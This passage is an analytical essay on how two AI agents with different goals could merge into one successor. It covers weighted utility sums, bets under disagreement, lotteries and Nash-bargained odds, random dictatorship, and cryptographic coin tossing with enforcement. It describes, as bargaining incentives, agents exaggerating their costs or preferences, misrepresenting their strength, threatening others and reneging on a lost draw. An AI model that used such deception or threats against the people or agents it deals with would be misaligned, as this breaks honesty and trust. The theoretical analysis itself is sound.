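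The two parties may also start with different prospects. The commenter's answer was to negotiate different weights and keep adding up the utilities as before. This works with curved frontiers but can fail with linear ones. Suppose the state in which A is cheaper has a probability of 0.7. An equal-weight successor gives A an expected 1.4 cakes and B 0.6. B would have expected 0.65 if each party had kept half the resource, so B refuses to merge. Any weight on A between 1/3 and 2/3 leads to the same allocation. Below 1/3, B gets everything in both states and A refuses. Only a weight of exactly 1/3 might help, but the successor is then indifferent in the more likely state and could choose any allocation there.

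The parties could solve the problem with a small lottery that gives a three-in-four chance of building the equal-weight successor and a one-in-four chance of building one that favours B. A then expects 1.05 cakes, compared with 0.85 without a merger, and B expects 0.775, compared with 0.65. Letting costs decide therefore sometimes requires a lottery too, though the lottery settles only part of the outcome.

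Ngo agreed that the commenter's reasoning holds for ideal bargainers and said he had phrased his example carelessly. He was concerned that the arrangement breaks down as soon as the bargaining is slightly less than ideal, and he gave three reasons.

He argued, first, that it rewards deception, including self-deception, because each party wants to exaggerate how hard it is to provide with cake. Although the successor serves the party that is easier to provide for, exaggerating makes sense during the negotiation, presumably because a party that seems hard to provide for can demand a larger weight in return. Once the weight is fixed, the same party wants to seem easy to provide for. A designer therefore has to guard against false claims in both directions.

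His second reason was that a party that learns it will get no more cake has a strong incentive to break the agreement. That is true, but the loser of a coin toss or a bet has just as strong an incentive, so this is no reason to prefer those remedies to the cost rule.

The third was that outsiders can exploit the rule. An ally of Alice might offer the successor cheaper pies on condition that Alice eats them, and some of Bob's resources would then go to feeding Alice. This is the baker's trick from the cake example. It does the most damage when costs are nearly equal, because the gain from following costs is then small and a tiny discount is enough to redirect everything. The rule is safest when the differences in cost are large and the rule depends on facts that neither the parties nor their allies can change, such as which ore a planet contains.

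### Betting on a disagreement

So far A and B have agreed on the probabilities. If they disagree, they can gain from the disagreement, and a successor that averages their beliefs loses that gain. This is why the two AIs in Dai's example of a locked safe refuse to merge. Each expects 2.7 from spending a dollar to try its own guess at the combination and 2 from spending it elsewhere, but the merged AI would try neither combination.

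Critch and Russell show that parties with different beliefs could agree to a bet instead. Alice and Bob own the same cake-cutting robot as before, and each still values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They instruct the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from halving the cake.

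The arrangement is a bet. Critch and Russell note that two people might bet 100 dollars on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, even if neither would ever base an important decision on the answer. Once they ask someone to settle the bet, Jackson's birth year matters to that person because it determines who gets the money. Likewise, the colour of the cake matters to the robot, though neither owner cares about it.

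No successor with a fixed weight can carry out this bet, because the weight settles who gets the cake whatever its colour, except at the two jumps, 1/3 and 2/3. When Alice's weight is 1/3, the robot is indifferent between halving the cake and giving it to Bob, so it could let the colour break the tie. Even then Alice never gets more than half, which is worth 20 to her, not 27. The same holds for Bob at 2/3.

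Critch and Russell therefore let the weights change. They prove that a plan is Pareto-optimal, judged by each party's own expectations, exactly when the successor follows two rules at every step:

- it estimates how well an action serves a party using that party's beliefs;
- it multiplies each party's original weight by the probability that party's beliefs gave to what the successor has observed.

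Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Seeing a red cake multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets it. The rule is not very sensitive to the starting weights, since any starting weight on Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82 produces the same bet.

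The proof uses an imaginary hidden coin toss, with odds equal to the parties' weights, that decides whether the successor lives in Alice's world or Bob's. In Alice's world the cake is red with probability 0.9 and only her utility counts. In Bob's it is red with probability 0.1 and only his counts. A plan's expected payoff in this imaginary problem is the weighted sum of what Alice and Bob each expect from it, so the best plans are the Pareto-optimal ones. When the successor sees a red cake, it uses Bayes' rule to raise its probability of being in Alice's world from 0.5 to 0.9. Critch points out that the algebra resembles learning but means something different. The change in weights changes which party the successor serves, but the successor has not concluded that Alice's goal is the correct one. If the parties share the same beliefs, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number,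 and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum.

The successor doesn't turn every disagreement into a bet. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob 60% sure of green, the bet would be worth 18 to each, less than the value of half a cake. If the answer were red, Alice's weight would rise only to 0.6, below the 2/3 at which the robot stops halving the cake. The bet becomes worthwhile when both are more than two thirds sure. With linear utilities, any disagreement makes a bet worthwhile. If two parties are each 51% sure of opposite answers, both expect 0.51 from a bet for all the metal and 0.50 from a split. On a flat frontier, a bet is like a coin toss that each party believes is loaded in its favour, so both prefer it to a fair coin.

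The extra value can decide whether a merger happens. If Alice and Bob each expected 22 without a merger, both would refuse a robot that halved the cake and accept one that settled the bet. Critch and Russell hope that such gains would make countries more willing to own a powerful AI system jointly and less likely to race to build their own.

The rules also make the merger worthwhile for both AIs in Dai's example. Suppose only one of the AIs can use what is in the safe. The successor could try both combinations and give the contents to the AI whose guess was right. By its own beliefs, each AI expects 2.7 from this, more than the 2 it would get if the successor left the safe alone. B gave A's combination a probability of at most 0.1, so if it opens the safe, A's weight rises to at least 0.9 and the successor gives A the contents.

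Yet this example also shows a troubling side of betting. At most one of the combinations can be right, so the two AIs together get at most 3 from the safe. The two dollars would have been worth 4 if spent elsewhere. Each AI expects to profit only because it is 90% sure that the other is wrong. Someone who gave both combinations the same chance would say that each AI had given up 2 for an expected 1.5 at most. A designer who works for the parties has reason to include the bet, because both want it, but a judge who cares how the parties actually fare has reason to ask where their confidence comes from.

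Critch and Russell's result assumes that each party knows exactly what the other believes and still does not want to change its mind, an assumption they call critical. If Alice is sure the cake is red because she saw the recipe, Bob should ask to see it too. That would remove both their disagreement and the gain from betting. Betting suits disagreements that remain after the parties have shared their evidence, as in Dai's story, where the two AIs start from different probabilities.

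A long-lived successor also keeps adjusting the weights. If A's beliefs give each of five successive observations twice the probability that B's do, weights that started equal become 32 to 1, and B's share falls to about 3%. B agreed to these adjustments because it expected to be the better predictor. Critch and Russell note that such a contract works only if the parties are still willing to uphold it after the bets are settled.

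### When only a lottery will do

The next table shows how much the parties give up by using a fair toss when another remedy is available. Each figure is what one party expects, and the other expects the same.

| Situation | Best remedy | With that remedy | With a fair toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal, square-root utilities | Divide it | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Iron and copper, valued differently | Give each party its preferred metal | 3 | 2 |
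| Cakes, linear utilities, costs still unknown | Serve the cheaper party | 1 | 0.75 |
| One cake, 90% sure of opposite colours | Bet on the colour | 27 | 15 |
| One indivisible prize, known costs, shared beliefs | Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |

None of the other remedies works in the last row, because the parties can't divide the prize, no unknown cost will decide between them, and they have nothing to bet on. The other remedies also fail for a single divisible resource with linear utilities if the parties want to merge fully, because the successor has no stable preference for a split. A and B could agree to take half each before they build anything, but that would leave little to merge.

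The parties also have to decide how much to stake on one toss. Critch assumes a single draw, after which the successor follows the chosen plan for good. Ngo's list of simple procedures includes one that picks a subagent at random for each decision. With linear utilities, the two methods give the same expected utility. With square-root utilities, separate tosses are better because they come closer to a division. Two tosses, each for half the metal, give each party an expected utility of 0.60, compared with 0.5 from one toss for everything.

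Dai's paperclip and staple AIs would do much worse with separate tosses than with a single one. Suppose they cut the universe into a hundred equal parts and tossed a fair coin for every part. Each AI would need to win at least 60 parts, which happens about 3% of the time, so in about 94% of cases neither would succeed. One toss for the whole universe gives each AI a 50% chance of controlling enough of it.

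One reader of Ngo's post thought that two parties would rarely be in this position. He argued that two merging AIs will want an agreement on the Pareto frontier, since otherwise they could find one that was better for both. Any such agreement can take the form of an expected utility maximizer, and the parties need to flip a coin only if the point they agree on is in a flat part of the frontier. Realistic agents have more complex preferences than a linear desire for one cake, so he expected the frontier to be curved and the merger to involve no chance.

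The first part of this argument is correct for parties who share their beliefs, by Critch and Russell's theorem. The claim about realistic agents is a guess, though a reasonable one for agents that want many different things. If A and B divide a hundred materials of similar value and rank them differently, a deal without a lottery misses the agreed point by at most about half of one material, or 0.5% of the total. If a single factory is 40% of the total, the deal can miss by as much as 20%. A designer can therefore judge the need for a lottery by the size of the largest item that the parties cannot split, or cannot split in a way the successor will respect.

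Having many materials does not help if both parties can turn any matter into what they want at the same rate, because the short pieces of the frontier then join into one straight line. An AI that wants as much of something as possible and can make it from almost anything may well be in this position. Opinions differ on how common linear goals are. One participant in the same discussions put most weight on linear returns when judging the value of cooperation.

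Another reason to expect lotteries to matter more in mergers than in bargaining generally is that agents have the most to gain from merging when going separate ways would ruin them both. This would happen if each needed 60% of the universe, or if they had only one factory between them. In those cases the frontier is flat between A winning and B winning. On the quarter circle, A and B can reach 0.71 each without a successor, because each can take half the metal and leave the other alone. The same goes for the iron and the copper. Agents may still merge in such cases, for instance to avoid having to enforce a long series of contracts, but they have less to gain. Lotteries could therefore be rare among pairs of agents in general and still common among the pairs with the strongest reasons to merge.

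## Drawing up the lottery and setting its odds

Once A and B have decided on a lottery, they need to agree on what it draws and with what odds. The simplest lottery picks one party's goal and gives it to the successor. A more general one picks the weights for a weighted sum of both goals, which allows agreements in which neither party wins outright. Setting the odds is a bargaining problem, and the result depends on what each party expects if they don't merge.

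### A draw over weights

A LessWrong commenter who writes as cousin_it gave a general recipe in the discussion under abramdemski's *Complete Class* (2018), a post about the foundations of decision theory. The recipe is for AIs with bounded utility functions, and it has three steps:

1. Allow any weighted sum of the parties' utilities. This reaches the "pointy" parts of the frontier, where one point is the single best option for some choice of weights.
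2. Allow weighted sums with a tie-breaking rule, such as "maximize UA + UB, and among equally good options maximize UA". This reaches some of the points at the ends of flat stretches.
3. Let the merging process choose at random which of these functions the successor receives. This reaches the rest of the flat stretches.

Another LessWrong comment concluded that bargaining should set a probability distribution over weights instead of the weights themselves. A single sample from that distribution would then give the successor its weights.

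In the cake example, half the cake is worth 20 to either Alice or Bob, and the whole is worth 30. They had agreed on expected values of 25 for Alice and 10 for Bob, but no fixed weight gave the robot a reason to deliver them. Now they toss a fair coin to set the weight on Alice at either 0.8 or 0.5. At 0.8, giving Alice the whole cake scores 24 and halving it scores 20, so the robot gives it all to her. At 0.5, halving scores 20 and giving the whole cake to either person scores 15, so the robot halves it. Alice expects (30 + 20)/2 = 25 and Bob expects (0 + 20)/2 = 10, as they agreed. Both weights are well away from 2/3, where the robot switches from halving the cake to giving it all to Alice, so a small error in either would not change what the robot does.

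Averaging the two weights to 0.65, instead of drawing one, would break the agreement, because the robot would then always halve the cake.

Even when the parties want a single winner, the draw can give the loser a small positive weight instead of zero. A successor that puts no weight on the loser has no reason to leave it anything, even things the winner can't use. Suppose 10% of the metal is an alloy that is useless for paperclips but fine for staples, and B's utility is its share of all the metal. With a fair draw between weights of 1 and 0 on A, B can count on an expected utility of only 0.5, all of it from winning. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, B also gets the alloy when it loses, which raises its expected utility to 0.55 at no loss to A.

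The parties should also draw only once. A successor that drew new weights every morning might melt down the paperclips it made the day before to make staples. After a single draw, it has one stable goal and can plan for the long term.

### Whether ties need a rule

Another commenter, jessicata, doubted that the recipe needs its second step. If the frontier is made of straight edges, any point on an edge is a mixture of the corners at its two ends. Weighted sums reach the corners, and a random choice between them reaches everything in between. The cake example works this way. cousin_it answered that he had in mind a frontier that changes smoothly from flat to curved, with no corner where the flat part ends. He added that this probably doesn't matter "if things are finite enough", and jessicata agreed.

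The disagreement matters little even when the frontier is smooth. Suppose A and B share three kilograms of metal. Each party values its first two kilograms at 1 unit of utility per kilogram, and the value of additional metal falls steadily from 1 unit per kilogram to 0 over the third. With equal weights, the successor is indifferent between all splits that give A one to two kilograms. With a weight of 0.51 on A, it gives A about 2.04 kilograms, and with 0.49 it gives A about 0.96. No weight makes giving A exactly 2 kilograms the single best choice, so the successor needs a tie-breaking rule to choose that split. But a fair draw between weights of 0.51 and 0.49 gives each party an expected utility of 1.4996, compared with 1.5 from a fair draw between exactly two kilograms and exactly one.

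Two reasons favor accepting this tiny loss and leaving out the tie-breaking rule. First, the rule is fragile, since a crumb from the baker is enough to override it, whereas at a weight of 0.51 an outsider would have to add about 0.02 to the successor's score to move A from 2.04 kilograms back to 1. Second, the rule takes the successor outside standard expected utility theory. An agent that breaks ties this way will give up any amount of UA for the slightest gain in UA + UB, which violates the condition that no outcome is so good that the tiniest chance of it decides every choice.

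### The agent that results

After the draw, the successor maximizes the expected value of a fixed weighted sum. It satisfies all the axioms, and if both weights are positive, it never overrules A and B when they agree.

The procedure as a whole is different. Let q be the chance that the draw favours A, and let the prize be indivisible, with utility 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. A successor with weight w on A would score the procedure at

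q·w + (1 − q)(1 − w)

Like any lottery, the procedure never scores higher than its better prize. If w and q are both 0.6, the procedure scores 0.52 and making paperclips scores 0.6. A successor built with that weight and told to hold the draw would rather skip it and make paperclips. At w = 0.5 everything scores 0.5, and the successor doesn't care whether the draw takes place. A and B therefore have to hold the draw before the successor has a utility function.

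Ngo raised a related difficulty. Harsanyi's theorem calls for a weighted average of utilities, not a probability distribution over weighted averages, so he thought that strictly speaking it rules out even a coin flip. This seems too strict, because the theorem's conditions apply to the successor, and each successor the coin might produce satisfies them. They fail only if we treat A, B and the coin together as a single agent with preferences of its own.

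### What odds both parties will accept

Suppose A and B know that if they fight, A wins with probability 0.5, B wins with probability 0.3, and the war ruins everything with probability 0.2. Each has utility 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise, so the disagreement point is (0.5, 0.3). If the successor is sure to achieve whichever goal it receives, a lottery that picks A's goal with probability q gives A an expected utility of q and B an expected utility of 1 − q.

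A accepts if q is at least 0.5. B accepts if 1 − q is at least 0.3, so q can be at most 0.7. Any q between 0.5 and 0.7 makes both parties better off than war. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the probability of ruin because the merger's only gain is avoiding ruin.

To pick a point in the range, the parties need a rule for dividing the gain. Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, chooses the option that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over disagreement:

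(q − 0.5)(0.7 − q)

The product of the two parties' gains is zero at both ends of the range and largest at the midpoint, q = 0.6, where each party gains 0.1. At q = 0.65, A would gain 0.15 and B 0.05, and the product would fall from 0.01 to 0.0075.

Writing dA and dB for the two parties' chances in a war, the same calculation gives a general formula:

q = (1 + dA − dB) / 2

The odds depend only on the difference between the two chances. In the first three rows of the next table, A's chance of winning stays at five thirds of B's and only the risk of ruin changes.

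| A wins the war | B wins the war | Ruin | Acceptable range for q | Nash bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 only | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.10 to 0.94 | 0.52 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.65 |

As war becomes more ruinous, the lottery's odds approach 50-50, since neither side can expect much from fighting. This fits Dai's remark that an AI should agree only if the merger gives it close to a 50% probability of success.

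The last row shows a weakness of the method. In the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor describes each player as choosing a fallback strategy in case the talks fail. The two fallbacks played against each other define the disagreement point. Suppose A switches to a more destructive fallback that lowers its own chance of winning by 0.05 and B's by 0.15. War is now worse for both, but A's chance in the draw rises from 0.60 to 0.65. A therefore has a reason to prepare for a worse war than it would want to fight. Setting the odds in proportion to the chances of winning would worsen this problem, because A's chance in the draw would then rise from 0.625 to 0.75.

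The successor may also fail. If it would succeed at paperclips with probability 0.91 and at staples with probability 0.90, A needs q to be at least 0.5/0.91, about 0.55, and B needs it to be at most 0.67. Nash bargaining then gives about 0.61.

All these calculations assume that the parties agree about the war. Suppose both put the risk of ruin at 0.2, but A thinks it would win with probability 0.6 and B thinks it would win with probability 0.5. A insists on at least a 0.6 chance and B will concede at most 0.5, so no fixed odds suit both. They could instead simulate the war, give the successor the simulated winner's goal, and toss a fair coin if the simulation ends in ruin. A then expects a 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 chance and B expects 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so both accept. If they agree that A would win with probability 0.5, the simulation gives A a 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 chance, which is the Nash result. This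 method is partly a bet and partly a lottery, and both sides must trust the simulation.

### Why odds survive a change of units

Odds have an advantage over weights because their meaning doesn't depend on how anyone measures utility. Suppose A's scale runs from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, so that winning is worth 10 to A and war is worth 5. A accepts the draw if 10q is at least 5, the same condition as before. The product of the gains becomes (10q − 5)(0.7 − q), which is ten times the old product for every q, so it is still largest at 0.6. Adding a constant to A's scale changes nothing either, because the constant cancels out of the gain.

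Equal weights, by contrast, have no definite meaning until the parties fix their units. On the new scales, a successor with w = 0.5 would no longer be indifferent and would make paperclips.

A bad rule can still make the odds depend on the units. If the parties chose q so that both gained the same number of units, q would be 0.6 on the original scales and about 0.52 after the change. Nash's rule avoids this, and so does another standard rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have had. Both rules give 0.6 in the war example because the parties' possible gains are symmetric and, as Diffractor notes, both rules treat symmetric parties alike.

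A weighted sum can't replace the bargaining. jessicata pointed out that Nash bargaining always ends at an outcome that maximizes some weighted sum, but that we can only find the sum afterwards, as a rationalization. In the war example, the matching weight is 0.5, and at that weight every value of q scores the same, so maximizing the sum doesn't single out 0.6.

### Dai's proposal of 2010

Dai returned to the problem in 2010, this time for an AI meant to represent a group of people. The usual utilitarian answer is to average their utility functions, but that requires comparing one person's utilities with another's. Dai proposed building a separate AI for each person, with that person's utility function, and setting a date on which a random draw would pick one of the AIs to take over the universe. Until then the AIs would negotiate, with help enforcing their agreements. He later added that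 a supervising process would govern the negotiations and make the draw.

The draw mostly serves as a disagreement point. With two people and a fair draw, each AI expects 0.5 if the talks fail. If there is a compromise that each values at 0.8, both AIs prefer it to the draw, so they agree to it, and whichever AI the draw picks will carry it out. Dai expected that the AIs would usually all cooperate, so it wouldn't matter which one won.

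The AIs must reach this agreement before the draw. Afterwards the winner can have everything it wants, worth 1 to it, and has no reason to accept 0.8. The loser would gain 0.8 from the compromise but has nothing left to offer in return. The agreement also has to bind the winner, which could otherwise gain 0.2 by dropping it. The AIs could make it binding by all adopting the compromise as their goal before the draw.

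The gain from negotiating before the draw can grow with the size of the group. In a group of ten, each person expects 0.1 from an even draw, so everyone would prefer a compromise worth only 0.15 to each. If no such compromise exists, as with two linear utilities and one resource, the draw goes ahead.

The same reasoning applies to a natural lottery. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to share some future resources while neither is sure which of them might come to dominate. A country that already knew it would win would have less reason to sign.

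One objection from readers of Dai's proposal was that powerful people would not give up their advantages for an equal chance. Dai replied that how much bargaining power each person gets is mostly a separate matter and that the odds could be unequal. For A and B, the odds of 0.6 and 0.4 would then become the new disagreement point, and a compromise would have to give A more than 0.6 and B more than 0.4.

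Another reader worried that people would exaggerate their preferences. Someone whose ideal amount of some good is 6 could program an AI to want 12, then have it settle for 6 in return for concessions on something else. Dai answered that this is a standard concern in bargaining theory, and that AIs will have to solve it anyway if they are to negotiate.

An AI might also gain leverage by threatening to do something terrible to the others if it wins the draw. Dai suggested a floor on each AI's utility function at the value of the original draw, so that terrible outcomes would count as no worse than the draw and the threats would lose their force. The floor would have to apply to the value of a whole plan, not to each final outcome. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, a fair draw between two AIs is worth 0.5. With a floor on each outcome, losing would count as 0.5 and the draw would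 be worth 0.75. The AIs would then reject a compromise worth 0.7 to each of them, which they would have accepted without the floor.

### Random dictatorship

Without the negotiations, Dai's proposal is the random ballot that Ngo suggested for subagents, with one vote each. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977), the philosopher Allan Gibbard described it as putting everyone's ballot in a hat, drawing one, and choosing the option ranked first on it. Voting theorists call this random dictatorship.

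When one ballot is drawn at random, nobody gains by lying, whatever the odds. If a voter's ballot is drawn, the voter gets whatever is at the top of it, and otherwise the ballot has no effect. A successor with fixed weights does give agents a reason to lie. If A and B have linear utilities and equal weights, A can win all the metal by reporting its utilities as 1% higher than they are.

Gibbard considered methods that collect a ranking without ties from each voter and use the rankings to assign a probability to each option. He called such a method strategy-proof if no voter can ever get a better lottery by misreporting. He proved that when there are at least three options, a strategy-proof method must be a random dictatorship with fixed odds if it gives no chance to any option that everyone ranks below the same other option. Gibbard credited this result to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.

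Gibbard also proved that, with three or more options, the only strategy-proof method that never selects a lottery when everyone prefers another is a dictatorship. His proof uses the same kind of case as the compromise worth 0.8. One voter ranks x first and z last, all the others rank z first and x last, and everyone ranks y second. If the voter who likes x has a 0.5 chance in the draw, and everyone values y at 0.8, then everyone prefers getting y for certain to the draw. But the draw never picks y, because no one ranks it first.

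Exaggeration is therefore a serious problem for Dai's scheme, because the negotiations that let the AIs find the compromise also restore each AI's reason to misstate what it wants. Gibbard's theorem covers only ranked ballots, but exchanging full utility functions probably wouldn't solve the problem, since Aanund Hylland later showed that random dictatorship remains the only option even when voters report utilities. An AI that can inspect another's source code can avoid the problem because it does not depend on reports.

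Gibbard listed the random ballot among the "unattractive examples" of strategy-proof methods. He is surely right about large communities, where one eccentric ballot could decide everything. The objection is weaker for A and B, because each would otherwise face a substantial chance of the other winning outright and an added risk of ruin.

*The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) proves that no version of the method that allows voters to be indifferent between options is both efficient and strategy-proof, even under a much weaker standard of strategy-proofness. Agents with narrow goals are indifferent between many options. A, for example, doesn't care what happens to metal it can't use. With only two parties, though, there seems to be a simple way around the problem. The draw decides who chooses first, and the other party then picks among the first party's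 tied favorites. Neither gains by lying in either role, and the alloy goes to B. Drawing lots for which party's goals get a weight of 0.99 and which get 0.01 has nearly the same effect.

Random dictatorship removes A's reason to lie about its goal, but A still gains by seeming stronger than it is, because the odds come from the disagreement point. If A convinces B that A's and B's chances in a war are 0.55 and 0.25 when they are really 0.5 and 0.3, A's chance in the draw rises from 0.60 to 0.65.

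## Tossing a coin neither side can rig and holding the loser to it

In reply to Dai's paperclip and staple example, one reader proposed that both AIs delegate their power, toss a coin they both trust, and build a new AI with the winner's utility function. For this to work, A and B need a coin that neither can rig and a way to make the loser accept the result. Cryptographers had largely solved the first problem by the 1980s. The second is harder, and solving it depends mostly on whether the parties hand over their resources before or after they learn who won.

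### A coin toss at a distance

If A tosses a coin in private and announces that it won, B has no reason to believe it. Blum's *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981) gives the example of a divorced couple who live in different cities and want to toss a coin to decide who gets the car. His solution, applied to A and B, has three steps.

1. A picks a secret number at random and sends B a scrambled version of it. Every number is one of two kinds, and the scrambled version doesn't show which.
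2. B guesses the kind and tells A the guess.
3. A reveals the number. B scrambles it again, checks that the result matches what A sent in step 1, and sees whether the guess was right. B wins if it was, and A wins if it wasn't.

Blum scrambles a number by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by n, a product of two large primes that B has chosen. For example, if n = 21 (3 × 7) and A picks 2, A sends 4. Picking 5 would also have produced 4, because 25 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 21. A quick calculation called the Jacobi symbol separates the two kinds of number, giving −1 for 2 and +1 for 5. For suitable primes, exactly half of the numbers that scramble to the same value are of each kind.

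To cheat in step 2, B would have to work out A's label from the 4. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help, since A was equally likely to have started from a number with either label. B could instead choose a bad n, for which all the numbers behind a scrambled value have the same label. A can test for this by asking B to produce numbers with labels that A picks at random. In Blum's version B must do this 80 times, and a bad n would pass with probability 1 in 2^80.

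To cheat in step 3, A would have to pick 2, hear B's guess, and then claim to have picked 5. This requires finding a second number with the same square and the other label, which is as hard as factoring n. Anyone who knows both 2 and 5 can factor 21, because their difference is 3 and their sum is 7. Blum used a 160-digit n and assumed that a thousand of the fastest supercomputers of 1980 could not factor it in five years. Mathematicians factored a 160-digit number of this type in 2003, so a modern version needs a larger n or a different way of scrambling.

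The toss is therefore safe only as long as A cannot do a certain calculation. Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018) note in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss* that no protocol of this kind is safe from a cheater with unlimited computing power. Two advanced AIs may not know what each other can compute. In Blum's scheme, only the party that hides the number gains from extra computing power, so the party with less of it should take that role.

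The same method works for uneven odds. If A should win with probability 0.6, A hides a digit from 0 to 9, B announces a digit, and A wins if the last digit of the sum is from 0 to 5. That last digit is random as long as either party picks at random.

### What a party can gain by quitting

A knows the result as soon as B announces its guess, but B has to wait for A to reveal the number. If A has lost, it can stop replying. If the rules then tell B to toss a coin of its own, A gets a second chance and wins overall with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

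Adding more rounds of messages reduces this advantage but cannot remove it. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) studies protocols in which a party must end with a result even if the other quits. If the protocol has r rounds and two honest parties always agree on the result, one party can shift the other's odds from 50% by at least 1/(8r + 2). That minimum is 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds and about 0.01 percentage points for a thousand.

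In Cleve's proof, each party always has a fallback, the result it would settle on if the other went silent at that moment. Before any messages, the two fallbacks are independent, so if both are fair they match half the time. By the end they always match. This agreement has to build up over r rounds, so at some point one party's fallback is more closely correlated with the final result than the other's. A cheater can exploit this by checking its own fallback before sending a message. If that is the result it wants, the cheater sends one more message and then quits. Otherwise it quits at once. Cleve listed 4r + 1 cheaters, most of which follow this plan for a particular round, and showed that their average bias is at least 1/(8r + 2), so at least one of them has at least that bias. None of them has to break any cryptography, so stronger cryptography would not help.

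Cleve also described a protocol that takes the majority of many tosses, but its bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√r. With 101 tosses, a cheater gains about 2 percentage points by waiting until the last one and quitting if it is about to lose. *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2009) reduced the bias to about 1/(4r), so Cleve's limit is close to the best possible. Its protocol relies on a special round whose timing neither party knows. Messages before that round reveal nothing about the result, and quitting after it is almost useless.

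### Counting a quitter as the loser

A and B want opposite results, so they can avoid most of this difficulty by agreeing that whoever quits loses. If A falls silent after losing, it still loses, and if it falls silent after winning, it gives up its win. *Game-Theoretic Fairness Meets Multi-Party Protocols* explains that a party can still bias Blum's coin under this rule, but only against itself. Cleve's limit still holds, but neither agent has a reason to cheat.

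The rule requires a way to tell who quit. A might receive B's guess, dislike it, and claim that B never sent one. Blum therefore has the parties sign their messages. In a dispute, a judge, which can be a computer program, collects the signed messages and forces the parties to finish the toss. Signatures don't help if B can block A's messages and then claim that A went silent, so the messages should go through a channel that neither party can block, such as a public bulletin board.

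When more than two parties merge, some could form a coalition to rig the draw. Dai's 2010 proposal, which has one AI for each person and chooses among them by lot, could use a tournament. Eight AIs would pair off and toss, the four winners would do the same, and a third round would decide the winner. According to Chung, Chan and colleagues, no coalition can improve its own chances in such a tournament or reduce anyone else's. The order of the messages matters, because if everyone hid all their numbers at the start and revealed them together, a coalition of most of the players could guarantee itself a win.

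Cheating is harder to prevent when a group tosses between only two goals. Chung and colleagues proved in 2018 that if at least two members support each goal, no protocol can stop a coalition of all but one member from gaining by cheating. In *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences* (2025), Zhang and Wu found protocols that protect against some coalitions of more than half the members, whatever value each member puts on each result.

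### The loser's reason to back out

Counting an agent that quits as the loser is useless if the loser doesn't have to honor the result. Ngo objected to coin tosses between agents because whoever loses has a strong incentive to renege.

Suppose, as in Dai's example, that A and B hold 50 units of resources each, and each needs at least 60 of the 100 to succeed. If they fight, the war ruins everything with probability 0.4. Otherwise, each side's chance of winning is proportional to what it holds. War therefore gives each a 0.3 chance of success, while a fair coin toss gives each a 0.5 chance if both honour it.

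If they toss first and A wins, B still has its 50 units. Handing them over gives B no chance of success, and fighting gives it a 0.3 chance, so B refuses to honor the toss. B might even avoid a fight by proposing another toss, since A would rather accept a 0.5 chance than go to war for 0.3.

Punishment would not help here, because B's utility is already 0 if it complies and no threat can make refusing worse than that. Agents with more to lose are easier to deter, but Forethought warns that sanctions and reputational damage stop deterring a state once it can gain a decisive advantage by breaking an agreement.

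Each party could leave a deposit with a trustee, who gives both deposits to the winner. The next table shows how much this helps.

| Deposit by each party | Winner holds | Loser holds | Loser's chance in a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 60 | 40 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 90 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With deposits of 10, the winner has the 60 units it needs, but the loser still fights because a 0.24 chance is better than none. With deposits of 40, it fights for a 0.06 chance. In both cases the deposits only change who is likely to win the war, and each party expects 0.3 before the toss, the same as without a toss. Only depositing the full 50 gives them 0.5 each. This calculation is probably too pessimistic about small remainders, because a party with 10 units is less able to ruin everything than one with 50. A deposit of a little under 50 might be enough in practice.

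States face the same problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that when countries fight over something they can't divide, the real obstacle to a settlement is that they can't commit to one. A lottery with the same odds as the war would spare both sides the fighting, but neither can bind itself to accept the result. AIs might do better if they can hand everything to an agent whose code both have inspected.

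### Handing over before the toss

A and B could combine Blum's toss with the handover as follows:

1. They build a successor that contains both utility functions and waits for the result of the toss before it acts on either.
2. A sends its scrambled number to B and to the successor.
3. Both parties transfer their 50 units to the successor.
4. B announces its guess.
5. A reveals its number, and the successor adopts the winner's goal. If either party misses its deadline, the successor adopts the other's goal.

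The transfers have to come before the guess, because A knows the result as soon as it hears the guess. If steps 3 and 4 were swapped, A could learn it had lost while still holding its 50 units. Once the successor holds everything, it can enforce the rule that a quitter loses, so the agents don't need a separate judge.

Neither party wants to transfer its resources to the successor first, because the other might then refuse. A design from the LessWrong discussions of mergers removes this risk. If only A transfers, the successor acts exactly as A would have, and if only B transfers, it acts as B would have. It tosses the coin only if both transfer. A party that goes first is therefore no worse off than before, and the other gains nothing by holding back.

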